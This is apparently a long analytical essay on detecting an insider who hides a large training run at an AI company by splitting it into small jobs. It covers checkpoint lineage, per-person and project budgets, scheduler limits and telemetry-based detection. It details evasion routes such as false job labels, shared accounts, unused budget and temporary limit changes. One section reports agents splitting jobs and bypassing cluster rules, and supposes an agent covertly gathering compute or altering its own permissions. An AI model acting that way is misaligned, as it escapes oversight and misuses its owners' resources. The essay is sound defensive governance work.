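| Data or code | Jobs that run the same program on the same data, even if their labels are false | Jobs whose program or data someone has altered | Work by everyone who uses the company's standard training program |

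Adding up jobs by person is the easiest method because employees have to log in. It is also the crudest, because a sweep of 200 small experiments and the first seventh of the hidden run each add about 100,000 GPU-hours to a person's total, so the total can't distinguish them.

Totals by project come closer to the "need" that a purchasing officer looks for, but an employee who works on three projects can usually choose which one a job counts against. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a system that takes this choice away from its AI research agents. An agent can think and edit files, but it has to request computing jobs, which separate software runs. The component that enforces resource limits then counts each finished run against the project's budget. A company could do something similar for people by having the scheduler identify the project from the folder that holds the code, although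 somebody would still have to decide which folders belong to which project.

A key based on code is harder to judge without data, and the Harvard records contain some. Zheng and colleagues counted jobs that resembled another user's job, using looser and looser definitions of resemblance. They were studying whether agents could learn from one another's failures, not looking for evasion. The shares in the last column are their figures divided by the cluster's total GPU-hours.

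| What jobs of different users had in common | Jobs | GPU-hours | Share of all GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical command | 246 | 123 | 0.02% |
| Identical submission line | 1,354 | 586 | 0.08% |
| Identical script name | 88,588 | 4,157 | 0.6% |
| Same general template | 619,801 | 125,000 | 17% |
| Same application | 2,137,001 | 348,000 | 48% |

A strict definition of matching code groups hardly any work by different people, but changing one word in a command is enough to get around it. A loose definition is difficult to get around, but it groups almost half the GPU-hours on the cluster, most of which are presumably from unrelated research that happens to use the same software. The problem is probably worse at an AI company, where nearly all large jobs may run one of a few in-house training programs. Data might separate projects better than code does, but unrelated projects also share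 popular datasets. Matching jobs by code seems more useful for deciding which jobs to look at than for deciding which need approval.

### Following a model from job to job

Lineage is the record of which job produced which checkpoint and which later job continued from it. A company can collect it where jobs read and write their files. When a job saves a checkpoint, the storage system gives the file a number and notes the job that wrote it. When another job loads the file, the system notes that too. Every checkpoint then has a known parent, and its total follows from the parent's:

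total of the new checkpoint = GPU-hours since loading the parent + total of the parent

The total resets to zero when a reviewer approves the model. With a limit of 10,000 GPU-hours, the hidden run stops after its first job, because the second would bring the checkpoint's total to 20,000. This holds even if the insider waits a year between the two jobs, asks a colleague to submit the second or moves it to another cluster, as long as the storage systems share their records.

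This limit can stay at 10,000, a twentieth of the workable limit per person, because most small experiments never feed into one another. Researchers who train something large will reach the limit, and the company wants to review those runs.

Adding up jobs is more complicated when a training run branches. Suppose a researcher trains a model for 6,000 GPU-hours, then tries three ways of continuing, each for 3,000. Each finished model took 9,000 GPU-hours to train, which is under the limit, but the researcher used 15,000 in total. Counting the whole family of checkpoints gives the full 15,000, and is consistent with the earlier argument for including abandoned branches.

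But a family can get very large. If a hundred researchers each spend 500 GPU-hours fine-tuning the company's main model, a single family total would reach 50,000 and all of them would need approval for small experiments. Starting a new family for each experiment that branches from an approved checkpoint solves this by giving each experiment its own total. A later job that merges checkpoints from two families should inherit both totals.

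Lineage tracking fails when one model learns from another without starting from its checkpoint. In distillation, the storage system records only a dataset of the teacher's outputs. A company could record which model wrote each dataset and add that model's compute to the student's total, but then everyone who uses a popular synthetic dataset would have that compute added to their total too.

The method also depends on who enters the labels. Many companies would find it cheaper to add a question to the job form asking which checkpoint the job continues from. Honest people will sometimes leave it blank or copy an old form without updating the answer. An insider who splits one training run into 72 jobs can answer "none" each time, and the records will then show 72 new models trained with 10,000 GPU-hours each.

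A label that users enter themselves works only if they answer truthfully. That may still cover most unapproved runs, if most of them come from researchers who didn't know the rule or had lost count. But the company can't assume that jobs are unrelated because their labels don't link them, so it has to infer links from other records.

Labels recorded by the storage system are much harder to falsify, provided that the people who run the system can't quietly alter its logs. The remaining gap is files that the system has no record of, such as a checkpoint that somebody copied out and brought back under another name. The company can block large jobs from loading weights that have no record. Researchers would then have to register models they download from outside, which is a small nuisance but also lets the company see which outside models its staff are building on.

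### Colleagues and shared accounts

Under a limit of 200,000 GPU-hours per person, four people could finish the hidden run in a month, each staying below the limit. If each person also kept up an average amount of ordinary work, it would take 13 people. Adding up each person's jobs therefore means that several employees have to keep the run secret instead of one, and any of them might report it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for companies to publish how they divide their computing, still lists internal conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about among the remaining risks.

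The colleagues might not be conspiring, since someone who lends an allowance to a teammate, as researchers at Google Brain did with their credits, may never ask what the jobs are for. The company could partly address this by adapting the bank rule on cash "by or on behalf of" a person. It would count each job towards both the person who submits it and the person it is for, and ask for the second name on the job form. As with checkpoint labels, this works only if the submitter answers truthfully. Lineage tracking doesn't need a truthful answer, because when four people continue one another's checkpoints, their jobs still count towards one model.

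Shared service accounts are harder to track. A service account belongs to a program, such as one that tests every new model overnight, and several employees may be able to submit jobs through it. Those jobs don't count toward any individual's total, and the account's own total is too large to help much. If a testing service used 3 million GPU-hours a month, the hidden run would add 24% if done in one month, which someone might notice, but only 4% a month if the insider spread it over six months.

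The simplest fix is to record who triggered each job and add the job's compute to that person's total. For jobs that start automatically, the company can give each service its own limit and a named owner who has to explain any growth in the service's compute use. The company can also restrict each service's account to the programs that service is supposed to run.

### Agents that launch jobs

AI agents now submit many jobs, and the companies that build the most capable agents also use them internally. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it, and note that AI systems as well as employees may have privileged access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that such a system might be able to launch training runs, change code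 and call other AI systems. They argue that no single check, such as a periodic audit, covers the combined risk, because it is hard to tell where one system ends and the next begins.

That difficulty rules out adding up jobs by agent. If every agent had its own allowance of 200,000 GPU-hours a month, an employee with ten agents would control eleven allowances, including their own, for a total of 2.2 million GPU-hours. That is three times the size of the hidden run. An agent that could start copies of itself would have no effective limit.

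The natural alternative is to add an agent's jobs to the total of whoever started it, which some systems already have the technical means to do. *PegasusAI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website through which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared clusters. Every agent runs under the scientist's identity and scheduler credentials, so the scheduler records its jobs as that person's. There are no service accounts, and the agent has no privileges that the person lacks. The same holds when scientists add machines from another cluster where they have an allocation, because only their own jobs may run on those machines.

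In one test, an agent repaired a failed reconstruction of a black hole image and resubmitted it as 55 jobs after two prompts from the user. All of them ran under the user's identity. The evidence comes from case studies and test deployments, which show that the bookkeeping works but give little indication of how well it would work against someone trying to get around it.

Studio also asks the user to confirm each submission of a workflow, which can contain hundreds of jobs. Approving whole workflows is sensible because it covers all the planned work. But users are confirming their own requests, so this can't replace a second person's approval when the total crosses the limit.

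The main argument for holding the person responsible is that an agent can't be held responsible. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that scientists behave carefully partly because they know their actions can affect their future. When an autonomous system goes wrong, the consequences fall on the people around it, who have to investigate and change how they use it. If no person were responsible for an agent's total compute use, nobody would have a reason to keep it down.

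An agent may have received its task from another agent, so the company has to follow the chain of delegation back to a person to find the owner. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes such chains, in which an agent can act for a person, a service or another agent. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would make the tracing possible, because it would record each research job's owner, with pointers to the agent that launched the job and to any jobs and agents the job started. The log would also list the job's code and datasets, but their table has no entry for the model the job started from, so a company using the log for approvals would have to add the parent checkpoint.

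*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a lasting identifier, linked to the people or organisations it acts for, so that investigators can tell apart otherwise identical agents. It also suggests assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owners. Someone would then be accountable for an agent that a timer starts every night, which otherwise can't be traced to a particular person.

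Personal ownership has a practical drawback, because people who use agents use more computing. On the Harvard cluster, users running agents were 19.5% of the users but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of the GPU-hours, about three times as many GPU-hours per person as everyone else. In the same proportions, the invented company's agent users would average roughly 315,000 GPU-hours a month and the others about 102,000. A limit of 200,000 would then stop a typical agent user every month. The company might raise the limit to 400,000, but one person could then complete the hidden run in less than two months without exceeding it. The Harvard figures come from one university, and Zheng and colleagues caution that agent users may have differed from other users to begin with. Still, heavier use of agents makes a total per person a weaker check and gives a company more reason to track lineage.

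An owner may also have little idea what an agent is doing. The agent processes that Zheng and colleagues observed had a median age of 7.5 days. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), practitioners worried about agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to stop them. Putting expiry dates on agents' permissions would help. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a right to act that ends at a set time, or sooner if the owner revokes it. If the right to submit jobs expired after, say, a week, an agent couldn't keep adding to the total of someone who had forgotten about it or left the company.

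Agents could also split jobs without anyone telling them to. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents which learn that small jobs start sooner may cut their work into unnecessarily small pieces, and they describe a hypothetical agent that submits five-minute jobs and saves its progress with checkpoints. They did see agents get around other rules to finish a task, for example by running production work on the part of the cluster reserved for tests. If an agent splits a run this way, its owner hasn't structured the jobs, because the owner didn't intend to avoid the threshold and may not know about the split, but a rule based on totals still applies.

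The worst case is an agent that works against its owner. Stix and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals and gather resources undetected while they automate research. Such an agent's jobs would appear in an innocent employee's total. A weekly statement of GPU-hours would give that employee a chance to notice work that nobody had asked for. Approval has to come through a channel that the agent can't use, or the agent could approve its own jobs. Similarly, Studio always asks before an agent writes outside the user's project folders, because the agent might otherwise change its own permission settings.

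A company could forbid agents to submit jobs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, give access to GPU clusters as an example of a use that a developer might prohibit. They want developers to disclose such prohibitions and how long their models run without human steering. But a ban would make agents much less useful in research. Zheng and colleagues think it would also be hard to enforce, because agents use the same commands as people, and on the Harvard cluster they already shared people's accounts.

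## Budgets that cap a project's total compute

A limit on each person's total compute has to be higher than ordinary use, so an insider with little other work has plenty of room under it. A budget limits each project's total instead. A manager might agree in advance that a robotics team may use 1.5 million GPU-hours this month, and the team can then start jobs of any size without asking anyone. Once the team has used up its hours, the scheduler either stops its jobs or puts them behind everyone else's until someone approves more.

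A project budget adds up compute the same way as a running total by project. Under a running total, the job that crosses the limit needs approval, whereas with a budget someone approves the whole amount before the first job starts and may never see the individual jobs. This saves reviewers a lot of work. If the invented company divided its 72 million GPU-hours a month equally among 48 projects, reviewers would consider 48 budgets of 1.5 million each instead of up to 7,200 large jobs.

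### Hard stops and lower priority

Many scheduler settings that look like caps only change the order of the queue.

Slurm can cap an account's total compute or only adjust the priority of its jobs. SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, part of the Slurm documentation, describes a limit on the total chip-minutes that an account and all the accounts beneath it may use. When they reach the limit, Slurm kills their running jobs and starts no new ones. Slurm's fair-share setting compares each account's past use with its promised share, and moves jobs up the queue if their account has used less than its share. This setting doesn't cap use, and accounts that have exceeded their share still run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*.

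Other companies run their clusters with Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, and add software that queues large jobs. Kueue and Volcano are two such queues, and Nvidia sells another called Run:ai. Their main settings compare with Slurm's as follows:

| Setting | What it measures | What happens beyond the limit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm, group limit on chip-minutes | Compute used over time | Slurm kills running jobs and starts no new ones | Hard stop |
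| Slurm, group limit on chips | Chips in use at once | New jobs wait | Hard stop |
| Slurm, fair-share | Past use compared with a share | Jobs move down the queue | Lower priority |
| Kubernetes, resource quota | Resources in use at once | Kubernetes rejects the request | Hard stop |
| Kueue, quota | Resources in use at once | Jobs borrow other teams' idle quota, or wait | Depends on the borrowing limit |
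| Kueue, admission fair sharing | Past use | Jobs start later | Lower priority |
| Volcano, deserved share | Resources in use at once | Jobs continue while other queues are idle | Lower priority |
| Volcano, capability | Resources in use at once | Jobs cannot go beyond it | Hard stop |
| Run:ai, maximum allocation | Chips in use at once | Jobs cannot go beyond it | Hard stop |

Most of the hard stops limit how many chips a team uses at once, not its total compute. A team with a quota of 1,000 chips can use 720,000 GPU-hours every 30 days, the same amount as the hidden run. Such a quota protects other teams' access to the cluster, but a company that wants to cap total compute needs a limit on chip-minutes, like Slurm's.

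Even that limit may allow far more than its administrator intended. By default, Slurm halves the weight of past use every seven days and compares the reduced total with the limit. The recorded total for a project that computes at a steady rate therefore never exceeds about ten days' use (seven days divided by the natural logarithm of 2). With a limit of 150,000 GPU-hours, the project could use nearly 15,000 a day indefinitely, or about 446,000 in 30 days. For a real monthly cap, SchedMD suggests turning off the decay and resetting the totals every month. It generally recommends keeping the decay, because if everyone uses up their allowance, the cluster sits idle until the reset.

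Kueue's quotas are flexible for the same reason. In an example from *Cluster Queue*, two teams have quotas of nine and twelve processors, and the first may use all 21 while the second is idle. If the administrator sets a borrowing limit of one, the first team can never use more than ten. Volcano's *Queue Resource Management* likewise describes a deserved amount, which a queue may exceed when other queues are empty, and a separate upper limit.

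Hard stops leave hardware idle, and companies care about this a lot. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes how Runway, which trains video generation models, reserves chips for each team but lets a shared queue borrow idle ones, evicting the borrowers when the owners need them back. Runway's GPU utilisation rose by over 20 percentage points. On the invented cluster, 20 points would be 14.4 million GPU-hours a month, or twenty hidden runs. A company probably won't give that up just to make it harder for an insider to hide a run.

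How much lower priority hinders an insider depends partly on whether the scheduler evicts running jobs. Slurm doesn't by default, but administrators can set it to cancel, requeue or suspend lower-priority jobs (SchedMD, *Preemption*). Kueue's admission fair sharing doesn't evict running jobs (Red Hat, 2026), so a job that starts on idle chips can finish even if the chips' usual users return.

### How Ai2 moved from priorities to budgets

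Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, describes what happened when researchers competed for GPUs under rules they could easily get around. Ai2 has thousands of Nvidia GPUs in clusters of 88 to 1,024. About 150 researchers use them for work ranging from language models to robotics, and at any moment they are requesting two to three times as many GPUs as Ai2 has.

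Under the old system, every job had a priority, and researchers could mark a job as uninterruptible. Each team could run uninterruptible jobs on only a certain number of chips, but its other jobs could use idle chips.

Researchers couldn't get chips quickly enough to fix bugs, so some started jobs that did nothing and connected to them later. They also raised the priority of their jobs until every scheduled job was marked "high" and lower levels got no GPU time. When a machine needed repair, engineers had to negotiate with the owners of protected jobs, and these negotiations took up most of the time they spent on support requests.

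Ai2 first tried controlling priorities more tightly, then gave important projects exclusive use of certain GPUs. This left chips idle because teams are ready to run experiments at different times. Ai2 concluded that it faced a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each try to get the most from a shared resource leave everyone worse off.

The new system gives each research effort a share of GPU time instead of particular GPUs. Ai2's leadership sets the shares before the jobs exist, based on the impact it expects from each effort, and managers divide their share among their projects and researchers. The scheduler uses the shares to decide which jobs go first. Ai2 reasons that nobody can forecast demand accurately without knowing the results of experiments that haven't been run, but people can debate and decide in advance which research matters most.

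Ai2 says arguments about how much GPU time a project deserves have moved from daily operations to an open budgeting process. Ai2 described the change soon after making it, so its account is better evidence of what went wrong with priorities than of how researchers behave under budgets. Going over a budgeted share also seems to lower a project's priority rather than stop its jobs, since Ai2 wants to keep all its GPUs occupied. But if two or three jobs compete for every GPU-hour, a low-priority job may hardly ever run.

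The run in the invented example would also be hard to hide on Ai2's largest cluster, because its 1,000 chips would take up nearly all of the cluster for a month, and dozens of colleagues would ask who was using the GPUs. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the same run would use 1% of capacity and might go unnoticed.

### Do budgets make splitting pointless?

People split jobs because approval rules apply to the size of each one. 72 jobs of 10,000 GPU-hours use as much of a project's budget as one job of 720,000, so splitting seems to gain nothing under a budget. A budget can stop a hidden run only if job size no longer matters, the scheduler charges every job to some budget, budgets match what projects really need, and budget holders watch how the hours are used. An insider would then have to take hours from the work of colleagues, who would complain.

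Job size doesn't affect the charge to a project's budget as long as the scheduler updates the total quickly. Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* gives the example of a team with high past use that submits 100 jobs at once. If Kueue updated the team's recorded use only later, it might start all 100 before the record reflected them. Kueue therefore adds a penalty to the team's recorded use as soon as it counts each job, which moves the rest of the batch further back in the queue.

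Job size still affects scheduling under a total compute budget, so people will keep splitting jobs for legitimate reasons. Slurm has a "safe" option that starts a job only if the remaining budget can cover it to the end. With 9,000 GPU-hours left, a job that needs 10,000 GPU-hours waits, while nine jobs that need 1,000 each can start. Administrators can also configure Slurm to favour small jobs in the queue, which rewards splitting. But some eviction rules in Slurm and Kueue tend to remove smaller jobs first.

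A more serious problem is that a budget makes splitting pointless partly by removing the review that splitting was meant to evade. Whoever gave the robotics team 1.5 million GPU-hours agreed to robotics research, but the scheduler will charge any job to that budget, including a single language model that uses half of it. This may not matter to a company that only wants to control costs, but one that wants to review new models before training also has to keep a limit on each model's total compute and make people state what a budget is for.

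Jobs also don't automatically count against a budget. Slurm doesn't enforce limits on accounts until an administrator turns enforcement on. SchedMD describes a usage factor for classes of jobs, and if an administrator sets it to zero, those jobs add nothing to the total. A limit for one type of chip works only if users have to name the type when they request chips, and SchedMD publishes a short program that rejects requests that don't name a type. Slurm attaches limits to a combination of cluster, account and user, so a company with two clusters has to divide a project's budget between them, or the project may get the full amount on each.

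A project's budget also needs to cover compute from outside the company's own clusters. Guerquin (2022), who introduced the Beaker platform on Ai2's behalf, writes that it runs researchers' jobs on the institute's own cluster and has also let them use cloud machines to meet deadlines. A company that uses one platform for both can count both against one budget. Chips that a team rents directly still fall outside the budget.

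Budgets fit real needs only roughly. Ai2 bases shares on how important the work is, not on an estimate of how much computing it will take. Its researchers want two to three times more compute than it has, so most shares must be smaller than people would like. But the same teams that want more over a year may leave most of their share unused for weeks while they prepare data or write a paper. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* (2026) reports that once its customers stop assigning fixed GPUs to teams, the chips beyond teams' guaranteed quotas become one of the most heavily used resources, and teams regularly go over their allocations. Much of that extra compute is presumably capacity that other teams have left idle.

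Budget holders watch their spending when they are short of compute. A team that runs out of hours on the 20th of the month will look at where they went, but a team with 10% left at the end has no reason to. Projects with the most unused hours therefore tend to have the least attentive managers, which makes an insider's use of those hours especially hard to catch. Even when compute is short, the cause can take time to find. Ai2's engineers admit that they were slow to identify what caused the parked jobs and inflated priorities, although researchers were waiting for GPUs the whole time.

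### How much fits into the slack

Slack is the part of a project's budget that its real work doesn't need. An insider who stays within the slack takes nothing that colleagues would miss. If each project has slack *s* a month, and the insider can charge jobs to *k* projects, then

unapproved maximum per month = *k* × *s*

months to finish a hidden run = size of the run ÷ (*k* × *s*)

Suppose each of the 48 projects needs 1.35 million of its 1.5 million GPU-hours, which leaves 150,000. An insider who can charge two projects has 300,000 a month, and finishes the hidden run of 720,000 GPU-hours in 2.4 months. Other values give these times:

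| Monthly slack per project | One project | Two projects | Five projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 GPU-hours | 24 months | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| 75,000 GPU-hours | 9.6 months | 4.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 150,000 GPU-hours | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 1 month |

Slack of 10% across the company comes to 7.2 million GPU-hours a month, ten times what the hidden run needs. With two projects, the insider has more room than under the monthly limit of 200,000 GPU-hours per person, which would make the run take 3.6 months. The company can apply both limits and enforce whichever is lower.

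Halving *k* has the same effect as halving *s* and is much easier. Slurm can reject jobs charged to an account the submitter doesn't belong to, so the company mainly has to remove people from projects they have left. A researcher who works on five projects can still charge all five.

Reducing slack hurts honest teams, because their needs vary. If the robotics team needs 10% more than usual one month, it uses 1.485 million GPU-hours and stays just within its budget. If the company had cut the budget to 1.425 million to halve the slack, the team would have to stop work or ask for more. A few such requests a month are tolerable, and they give someone a reason to look at what the team is doing. But if most teams run out every month, the approvers will soon approve every request.

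### Padding, expiry and idle chips

The company can't determine *s* from its records, because people have reasons to make their needs look larger than they are. NVIDIA reports that some researchers take more GPUs than they need early in the day so they will have them later. Teams can also inflate their budget requests. A team that needs 1.35 million GPU-hours and expects reviewers to cut a quarter of every request will ask for more than it needs. If it asks for 2 million, the reviewers will think they are being strict when they grant 1.5 million, which is still 150,000 more than the team needs.

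The problem gets worse if unused hours expire and next month's budget depends on this month's use. The team then has a reason to use its last 150,000 GPU-hours, even on useless work. Ai2 cites an example from Ghodsi and colleagues' 2011 paper *Dominant Resource Fairness*, in which a search company gave machines only to jobs that kept them busy, so users added infinite loops to their code. A company that judges need by use learns very little, because its records will show a fully used budget whether the last 10% went to a marginal experiment, a loop or a hidden model.

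Letting teams save unused hours removes the pressure to waste them but can make a hidden run harder to notice. A project that saves its full budget of 150,000 GPU-hours a month for four months has 750,000 available in the fifth, enough for the whole hidden run in 30 days. The run finishes at about the same time as it would have under monthly expiry, but colleagues have only one month to notice it instead of nearly five. It might be better to return unused hours to a common pool and promise that this won't reduce the team's next budget. The company would then at least see accurate figures for unspent hours, though some managers may not believe the promise.

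Free use of idle chips is a bigger loophole than slack because the formula doesn't cover it. A company may decide not to charge budgets for jobs that run only when nobody else wants the chips, since the hardware costs nearly the same either way. If 5% of the invented cluster is idle, such jobs could use up to 3.6 million GPU-hours a month, five times as many as the hidden run. The scheduler may interrupt these jobs often, but training can resume from the checkpoints it already saves in case of hardware failure. The company could leave idle-time hours out of the budget but still count them towards the model's total, so that an idle-time job would need approval once its model passed the limit.

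### Managers who approve their own use

Ai2's managers divide GPU time among the projects they oversee, and OpenAI's leadership gives managers flexible pools of compute. This is sensible, because managers know their teams' work better than executives do. But many managers at AI companies also do research, so some will be allocating compute to their own projects.

A manager whose five projects each get 1.5 million GPU-hours a month has 7.5 million to divide. Moving 720,000 of these to a project of their own takes less than 10% of the total and covers the whole hidden run in a month, so the manager doesn't need slack, a second project or small jobs. Slurm applies the group's limit to the sum of all the accounts beneath it, so the manager can't exceed 7.5 million, but a director who looks only at that sum will see that the group is exactly on budget.

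The manager's project will usually be a real one that colleagues know about, so forbidding managers to fund their own work would be excessive. Instead, the company can require someone else to approve the budget for any project on which the manager personally runs jobs. The director should also get a list of the group's projects with the size and purpose of each, because an unfamiliar project is easier to notice than a change in a total.

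These checks work only if managers can't change the limits themselves. The Kubernetes documentation advises administrators to restrict who may edit or delete a quota. In Slurm, changes to a limit take effect immediately, and lowering a limit doesn't cancel running jobs. A manager who can change limits could raise a project's limit for an hour, start a long job and then restore the limit, leaving nothing unusual in the current settings. The company therefore needs to record every change in a log that managers can't alter.

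The second approver shouldn't report to the manager, because few people would refuse their own boss a budget and even fewer would ask what it was for.

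## Finding a split run in the records of a cluster

Running totals and budgets depend on labels that show which jobs belong together. An insider who wants to hide a training run will probably leave those labels blank or fill them in falsely. Detecting the run then requires linking its jobs through other cluster records, such as when each job ran, which files it opened, how many chips it had and how heavily it used them.

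No one seems to have published a test of finding split runs in cluster records inside an AI company. The closest work is about cloud companies, whose customers might split a training run to stay under a legal threshold.

### A method for cloud companies

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could probably detect such splitting with records they mostly keep already. They make five assumptions:

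1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They can share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
5. Customers want a new model within about 18 months.

Because of the last assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to make secret training take three years or more, not to make it impossible. By then, they expect other developers to have overtaken the hidden model.

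The first of the method's two steps sorts individual jobs. If the customer declares a job as training, the cloud company accepts that. Otherwise it measures the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines, which is how much data they can exchange each second. A job above the limit on all three is "training", a job above one or two is "potentially training", and the rest are "non-training". For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the former US executive order, so that the screen still catches the pieces of a larger run.

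The second step adds up the jobs that the first step flagged for each customer. For every period of time, the cloud company calculates one sum for jobs that ran one after another, one for jobs that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data, and one for both kinds together. It inspects the customer if any sum exceeds the legal threshold or if the combined jobs exceed a second limit, on operations per second. Seferis and Fist would set that second limit low enough that training a frontier model under it would take at least three or four years.

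The speed limit is the cleverest part of the method because splitting a run into consecutive jobs doesn't change its speed. A thousand chips do the same number of operations per second on one month-long job as on 72 shorter jobs in a row.

### The hidden run under this method

The invented hidden run is a useful test. Seferis and Fist count the operations the chips could do at their rated speed, so the 40% efficiency doesn't affect the count. Each ten-hour job on 1,000 chips is 1,000 × 36,000 seconds × 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^22 operations. For the speed limit, doing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1.1 × 10^18 a second, and doing them in four years takes about 7.9 × 10^17.

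| Test | Hidden run | Limit | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in one job | 3.6 × 10^22 | 10^24 | No, 28 times below |
| Operations per second in one job | 10^18 | 7.9 × 10^17 to 1.1 × 10^18 | Yes at four years, no at three |
| Bandwidth between machines | 125 servers working in step | Speed of the best connections between chips | Depends on the measurement |
| Operations in all 72 jobs | 2.6 × 10^24 | 10^26 | No, 39 times below |
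| Operations per second across the 72 jobs | 10^18 | 7.9 × 10^17 to 1.1 × 10^18 | Yes at four years, no at three |

Whether anyone inspects this customer depends on the choice between three years and four, and a cloud company could reasonably choose either.

Bandwidth determines only whether the second step considers the jobs at all. A job on 125 connected servers will probably exceed the limit if the cloud company uses the network's rated speed, but it might not if the company uses measured traffic. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 Nvidia H100 chips that one project used to develop medical language models. On two large jobs, the busiest network port peaked at 22.6 and 18.9 gigabytes a second, against a rated 100. These figures are one-minute averages, so short bursts may have been much faster, but a limit set at the rated speed would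 miss real training jobs if the company compared it with such averages.

Seferis and Fist wrote the method to enforce laws about frontier models, so it isn't a flaw that a run of 2.6 × 10^24 operations falls far below 10^26. A company using the method on its own staff needs its own limits. The limit on the total can be the approval threshold, which is 3.6 × 10^22 operations on these chips.

The speed limit is harder to lower. One chip running continuously for three years uses about 26,000 GPU-hours, so a limit that stopped anyone from reaching 10,000 GPU-hours in three years would forbid even that. The company would have to decide what size of run it wants to catch and the minimum time such a run should take. To keep a run of 720,000 GPU-hours from finishing within a year, it would look at any chain of jobs that averages more than 82 chips.

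### How well the argument holds

Seferis and Fist defend their method with three claims and report no experiments, so "likely feasible" is a judgement about an argument.

Seferis and Fist first claim that sorting jobs works even if customers disguise them. A customer can add pointless computing or network traffic to a training job but can't remove what the training needs, so a job that exceeds a limit will still exceed it when disguised. This seems right, but many other large jobs exceed a limit too, and somebody has to inspect them. Seferis and Fist accept this because few customers can afford frontier training, so there would be few inspections. Large jobs are routine inside an AI company, so this part of the argument fails there.

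The second claim is that the method catches jobs that run one after another. For the speed limit, that follows from the arithmetic. But the method adds up all of a customer's consecutive flagged jobs without evidence that one continued from another, while for jobs that ran side by side it requires evidence that they exchanged data. Applied to employees, this gives a total per person, and a limit as low as 10,000 GPU-hours would stop nearly everyone.

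The second step, taken literally, also can't be computed for a busy user, because a hundred jobs can be combined in about 10^30 ways. But the total depends only on the largest sum of non-overlapping jobs, which a program can find quickly.

Their third claim is that the method catches jobs running side by side. They say this fails if the pieces of a run can train with almost no communication. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulator to estimate that low-communication training could already reach the scale that laws regulate.

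The five assumptions hold unevenly, and mostly better inside a company than across the cloud industry:

| Assumption | For cloud companies | Inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Plausible for frontier models, much less so for a run on 1,000 chips | Holds, if the company knows about every cluster its staff rent |
| Good records of each job | Mostly true, though not every provider collects detailed chip readings | Holds, and the company may also read code, data and output |
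| Known identities | Payment details show who pays | Logins show who submits, except for shared accounts |
| Shared information | Only partly in place, and international cooperation is the main obstacle | Needs only an internal decision |
| Customers in a hurry | Plausible for a commercial developer | Doubtful for an insider |

The last row is the most worrying for a company. A commercial developer whose model is three years late has lost its market, but an insider may want a model for a purpose that doesn't depend on being first. Seferis and Fist also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third each year. After three years a run would need only about a 27th as many operations, so a fixed limit becomes much less effective in the time a patient insider takes to get under it. They recommend reviewing the limits regularly.

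### Recognising training from chip readings

The method first checks a job's size, but a large job might be training a model or running a finished one for customers. Other researchers have measured how well a program can use the hardware's behaviour to tell these kinds of work apart. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that Seferis and Fist's approach relies on each cloud company being able to do this for its own chips.

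An early test only tried to tell training jobs apart. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues published chip readings from 3,430 jobs in which they trained 26 kinds of neural network, mostly for images. Given one minute of readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, the best of their programs identified the kind of network 93% of the time if the minute came from the middle of the job, and about 90% of the time if it came from a random point. No method got above about 83% on the first minute of a job, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because loading data produces similar readings whatever the model. Many jobs used several chips, so the data contained more than 17,000 series of readings. If series from the same job appeared in both the training and test data, the reported accuracy is higher than it would be on new jobs.

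Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a program could tell if a chip is training a model, which is the question that matters to a regulator. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, once a second, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The runs included training, answering queries with finished models, mining cryptocurrency, rendering video and leaving the chip idle. The program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training. It helps that a model learning from a piece of text has to process it forwards and then work backwards through the calculation, and the backward step takes about twice as much computing as the forward one. Detection fell when the researchers disguised the training, most of all with methods that the program hadn't seen.

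A chip's readings of itself are only as trustworthy as the software that collects them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program separated training, use of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power draw drops when it updates the model's weights.

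A company would rarely need a probe, because most insiders can't alter the monitoring software. An independent measurement would be worth having as a check on the administrators who can.

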